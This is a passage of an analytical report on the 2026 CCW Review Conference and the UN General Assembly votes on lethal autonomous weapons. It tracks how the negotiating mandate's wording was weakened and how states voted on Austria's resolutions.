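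Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee handling the mandate, proposed a draft protocol by 2028 instead, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the two years. This was five days more than the group of seven wanted, spread over twice the time. The United States proposed five years of work towards a non-binding text. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the United States and Russia had already made clear that they preferred "discussions" and voluntary "guidelines".

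The conference nearly stalled over procedure. Russia wanted to limit observer organisations to a slot at the end of each day, and to end that slot if any party objected that a speaker was being political. Its target was the European Union, which often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Two smaller CCW meetings the week before had ended without adopting an agenda because of this demand (Løvold 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). On Monday 16 November Russia also blocked the Review Conference's agenda.

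When delegates reached the mandate, a clear majority supported Schialer's two-year plan, and a dozen states backed the one-year deadline. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, though the headline of its announcement, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, mentions only support. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, a Swissinfo report reposted by Ziegler (2026), describes nearly 100 countries as favouring negotiations on a binding "ban". That is too strong if it refers to the same count, since a binding instrument need not ban anything.

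The majority then made concessions for two days. The table follows the account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol"; new rules only "where necessary" |
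| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A "protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol"; then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
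| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia refused the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised negotiations of any kind. Russia also reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". But the majority had made the more important concession earlier in the night, when it replaced "protocol" with "instrument" in the hope of winning over Russia and the United States. A protocol binds the states that join it, while an "instrument" could be a set of guidelines. Even if Russia had accepted the 2:00 text, the parties would have been negotiating something of unknown legal status.

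The proposals to "clarify" and "codify" the law also resembled Portugal's 2021 compilation. They reflected the opponents' view that the necessary rules already exist and only need writing down, and they allowed new rules only as an exception.

#### Where the listed states stood

Four of the seven countries behind the one-year proposal (Austria, Brazil, Mexico and Panama) were on the campaign's list, as was Peru, whose ambassador wrote the two-year version. Egypt had asked in October for negotiations with a fixed end date. Pakistan told the conference on Tuesday that the convention's credibility depended on "one defining decision". All of these states wanted negotiations, but on different timetables.

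China's position is less clear. None of the main press accounts lists it among the objectors, and it was not among the five states that voted against an October resolution in New York calling for negotiations. The final mandate, which provides for more talks in Geneva and decisions by consensus, also fits China's 2025 working paper. China may have been content to let Russia and the United States object, but this is speculation.

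#### Two readings of the result

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, said that the parties had "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. He expected the talks to work out which weapons states can forbid and which they can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, and Nakamitsu urged countries to start work the following Monday.

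Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and said it did not set out a clear path to a binding instrument. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called it "disappointing". Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

The sequence of mandates somewhat supports Thöni's view. The expert group was to work on "possible measures" in 2021, on "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and on "an instrument" in 2026, so each task has been closer to a finished text. The campaigners are right on the legal question. The 2:00 draft included the two-tier design that Thöni described, as "prohibitions and restrictions", but the conference removed it. The new wording does not require a binding result, and "elaborate, by consensus" was already the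 formula in 2021. Russia and the United States can therefore object to the content of the instrument and later to its becoming a protocol.

The treaty's supporters could have blocked the mandate too. The campaign had urged governments to reject anything less than a protocol as "a meaningless waste of resources", but no government did so. Blocking it would have left the CCW without a mandate on autonomous weapons, and the supporters would have needed another forum for negotiations.

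### The Article 8 route

As one alternative, any party can use Article 8 of the convention to send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol. The Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views. If a majority agree, currently at least 65 of the 128, the Secretary-General must convene a negotiating conference open to every state. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots recommended using this route if the Review Conference could not agree on a mandate to negotiate.

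Of the 76 states ready to negotiate on the draft elements, 70 are parties to the CCW, five more than necessary. But some may be unwilling to negotiate over the objections of Russia and the United States. The 47 countries behind Brazil's September statement said they wanted "a consensus outcome", and some of the 76 have never explicitly supported a binding instrument. The proposal would fail if six of the 70 parties declined and no others took their place.

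No government appears to have tried to use Article 8 for autonomous weapons. The parties adopted the convention's two newest protocols without a special conference of this kind, approving the one on blinding lasers at their first Review Conference in 1995 and the one on explosive remnants of war at an annual meeting in 2003.

It is also unclear whether such a conference could take decisions by vote. Article 8 provides for the adoption of new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and governments adopted the convention by consensus in 1980, so Russia could argue that any addition also requires consensus. Supporters could answer that consensus is a customary practice of CCW meetings that does not bind a new conference. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, writes that the practice "has gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement". The conference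 would probably have to settle this when it adopted its rules of procedure, which could reopen the dispute. If Russia prevailed, a majority could open negotiations without its agreement but could not adopt a protocol without it.

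## Regional declarations and General Assembly votes

The CCW works by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a text alone. Treaty supporters therefore also made their case at regional meetings, most of which do not include the main opponents, and in the UN General Assembly, where other states can outvote them. The Assembly has 193 members and the CCW has 128 parties, so at least 65 UN members have no say in CCW decisions. In autumn 2022, 70 states made a joint statement on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee. Austria's first resolution built on that statement a year later, according to Stop Killer Robots.

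### Three regional declarations

Costa Rica, which had been on the campaign's list since 2016, hosted a conference of Latin American and Caribbean governments in February 2023. More than 30 of them adopted the Belén Communiqué, which calls for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. The Caribbean Community, a bloc of 15 mostly island members, adopted a declaration in Trinidad and Tobago that September. In April 2024 the Economic Community of West African States issued the Freetown Communiqué at a conference in Sierra Leone. Both later declarations made the same basic demand, so none of the three calls for a ban alone.

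The Caribbean and West African declarations matter mainly because they came mostly from governments that were not on the list. It included no member of the Caribbean Community and only one West African state, Ghana. Barbados, Cabo Verde, Sierra Leone and Trinidad and Tobago later co-sponsored Austria's 2025 General Assembly resolution. A regional declaration also gives a small diplomatic mission a ready-made position.

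Some members of a regional bloc may not share its position, though. Mali and Niger voted against Austria's first resolution in committee in November 2023. Both were still formally members of the West African bloc in April 2024, although they had announced that they were leaving.

### What a resolution can do

Only Security Council resolutions are binding, as Computer Weekly notes, so a General Assembly resolution can't require an army to give up a weapon. The Assembly can use a resolution to ask the Secretary-General for a report, set up meetings and keep a subject on its agenda.

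The Assembly can also open treaty negotiations by a vote, as it did in December 2016 for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. It can even adopt a treaty that has failed elsewhere. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference, and a few days later the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3.

A majority in the General Assembly could start negotiations on autonomous weapons over Russia's objections, but none of the three resolutions that Austria led between 2023 and 2025 included a mandate to negotiate.

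### Austria's resolutions

Each resolution goes through two votes, first in the First Committee and then in the full Assembly (the plenary). The figures below are votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

| Resolution | First Committee | Plenary | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | 1 November 2023: 164–5–8 | 22 December 2023: 152–4–11 | Governments' views and a report by the Secretary-General |
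| 79/62 | 5 November 2024: 161–3–13 | 2 December 2024: 166–3–15 | Consultations in New York, open to all states |
| 80/57 | 6 November 2025: 156–5–8 | 1 December 2025: 164–6–7 | Completion of the draft elements in Geneva |
| 2026 text | October 2026: 163 in favour, 5 against | December 2026: count not known | Negotiations |

A resolution's committee and plenary votes can differ simply because different numbers of delegations take part. In 2023, 177 states voted in committee and 167 in the plenary, so the resolution lost twelve yes votes although opposition had barely changed. In 2025, turnout and support both rose between the two votes. Small changes from year to year are therefore weak evidence of changing opinion. Human Rights Watch (2024) highlighted the "record number" of yes votes in the 2024 plenary, but support in committee had fallen from 164 in 2023 to 161 in 2024.

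#### The 2023 report

On 5 October 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, urged governments to conclude a treaty by 2026 with prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons. That autumn Austria and 42 co-sponsors put forward a much more limited resolution. It stressed an "urgent need" to address the weapons and required Guterres to collect views from governments, international organisations, the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and industry.

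The committee held 11 separate votes on parts of the text before approving it, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Unlike in Geneva, opponents in New York could only record their objections.

The resolution led to the Secretary-General's 2024 report and the 58 replies to his request for views. This was useful because the campaign had spent years inferring governments' positions from speeches, and governments now had a reason to write them down.

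#### The New York consultations

Resolution 79/62 led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025, the first UN talks on the subject open to every state. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that 96 states attended.

Russia told the First Committee that November that the consultations had amounted to a limited number of states repeating well-known positions, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). The complaint about numbers is weak, since 96 states make up about half of the UN's membership, but the one about repetition is harder to dismiss. The consultations had no mandate to negotiate a text, and Austria's next resolution did not ask for another round.

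#### The return to Geneva

Resolution 80/57 encouraged governments to hold "further exchanges", without saying where or in what form. Its most specific request was for CCW parties to work towards completing the draft elements "with a view to future negotiations". The campaign called this "modest" and was disappointed that the resolution did not launch negotiations.

The expert group adopted its elements in September 2026, but the resolution probably contributed little to this, because the group already had that task.

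The 2026 resolution went further by calling for negotiations. In the First Committee, 163 states voted for it, a majority of more than 30 to 1 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The vote was not binding in Geneva, where Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" the following month.

On 3 December 2026, the plenary voted on the First Committee's resolutions, according to *核禁条約参加呼びかけ/９年連続 国連総会決議/日本は反対* (2026) in the Japanese newspaper しんぶん赤旗. The Assembly therefore almost certainly adopted the autonomous weapons text, but its vote count does not appear to have been published by 5 December.

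### How the 31 listed states voted

If the 31 states on the campaign's list were a cohesive group, they should at least vote together on resolutions this mild. The Holy See and Palestine have no vote in the Assembly. The table checks the other 29 against the official roll call for 2024, in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), and the results for 2025, in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The 2025 account lists only the states that voted no or abstained, so any other state either voted yes or did not vote.

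| Listed states | Plenary, 2024 | Plenary, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria, Austria, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Djibouti, Ecuador, Egypt, El Salvador, Ghana, Guatemala, Iraq, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Morocco, Namibia, Pakistan, Panama, Peru, Uganda, Zimbabwe | Yes | Yes or no vote cast |
| Argentina | Yes | Abstained |
| China, Nicaragua | Abstained | Abstained |
| Venezuela | No vote cast | Yes or no vote cast |
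| Holy See, Palestine | Not entitled to vote | Not entitled to vote |

In 2024, 26 of the 29 states on the list voted yes, two abstained and Venezuela did not vote. A past call for a ban made very little difference to how a state voted, since 90 per cent of the listed states voted yes, compared with 85 per cent of the other 164 UN members.

In 2025, three of the seven states that abstained were among the 29 listed. None of the 29 voted against the resolution in either year.

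Bolivia may have voted for the 2025 resolution or missed the vote, since it neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. United Nations roll calls show that it had voted on another text in the First Committee that autumn, so it had not lost its right to vote. Only 16 of the Assembly's 193 members cast no vote on the day of the resolution, so most of the 26 listed states in the same position probably voted yes.

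Venezuela has no recorded vote in 2024, probably because of unpaid dues rather than opposition to the resolution. The UN Charter suspends the vote of a member that falls two years behind on its contributions. Eleven of the listed states co-sponsored the 2025 text: Austria, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Palestine and Venezuela. They made up about a third of both the list and the resolution's 31 sponsors.

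#### The three abstainers

The UN's summary of the 2025 vote does not explain why Argentina, China and Nicaragua abstained, but their other votes suggest possible reasons.

Argentina changed its vote from yes to an abstention in the same year that the United States went from yes to no and Israel from an abstention to no. On the day of the 2025 vote, Argentina was also the only state to join Israel and the United States in opposing a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. The three also voted with six other states against a resolution on AI in the command of nuclear weapons. Argentina's abstention therefore looks like part of a general shift towards the United States rather than a new view of autonomous weapons.

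The United States supported a related resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed it in 2025, objecting to "the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime" (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The same objection may explain its vote on autonomous weapons. Argentina also abstained on the military AI resolution.

Nicaragua seems to have moved in the other direction. On the same day, only Nicaragua, China, Iran, North Korea and Russia voted against a resolution on steps towards a world without nuclear weapons. Nicaragua had not voted against or abstained on the first autonomous weapons resolution in 2023.

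China abstained in all three plenary votes, including the vote on resolution 80/57, which explicitly supported the Geneva talks. Its preference for keeping the subject in Geneva therefore does not seem to explain that abstention. It may have been reluctant to endorse the prospect of negotiations, or it may have wanted to keep its options open.

All three states had called for a ban, but by 2025 their votes matched the positions of their wider alliances at least as closely as their own earlier statements. The other listed states voted more consistently, but so did most of the Assembly.

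### Why a yes vote is not a call for a ban

Campaigners sometimes present these votes as support for a treaty, although the 2024 resolution mainly organised a round of talks. After the 2024 plenary vote, Human Rights Watch argued that the result highlighted the urgent need to negotiate a treaty "to ban" the weapons. Stop Killer Robots headlined its article on the committee vote *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024).

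Resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), is similarly cautious. It never uses the word "ban" or the phrase "meaningful human control", referring only to "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force". It mentions a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations only to note that the Secretary-General had called for one, so a government could vote for the resolution without supporting such an instrument.

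The resolution also reaffirms that nobody may use a weapon that can't comply with international humanitarian law, which opponents of a treaty already accept. Another paragraph recognises that new technologies could "help to better protect civilians in conflict in certain circumstances", much as several of those opponents have argued.

A state could support the 2024 resolution and still oppose a treaty. Australia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States all voted yes after resisting a treaty in Geneva. India, which had voted against the first resolution, abstained on the second.

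In 2025, 164 states voted for 80/57, while Automated Decision Research counted at most 130 supporters of a legally binding instrument around that time. By this rough comparison, at least 34 of the yes votes came from states that had not declared support for binding rules, even if every supporter voted yes. Fewer than 130 states wanted an outright ban, since the count includes states that want only regulation.

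An abstention doesn't reliably show a state's views on a ban either. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all abstained in 2024, and they may have done so more out of worry about Russia's army than because of any settled view on the law. China also abstained, although it had called for a ban on using such weapons.

A resolution that convened treaty negotiations in New York would be a much better test of support for a treaty. It would probably attract fewer votes, because governments would have to decide whether they wanted a treaty even if the main military powers stayed out. In 2016, 113 states voted for the General Assembly resolution that convened negotiations on a nuclear weapons ban.
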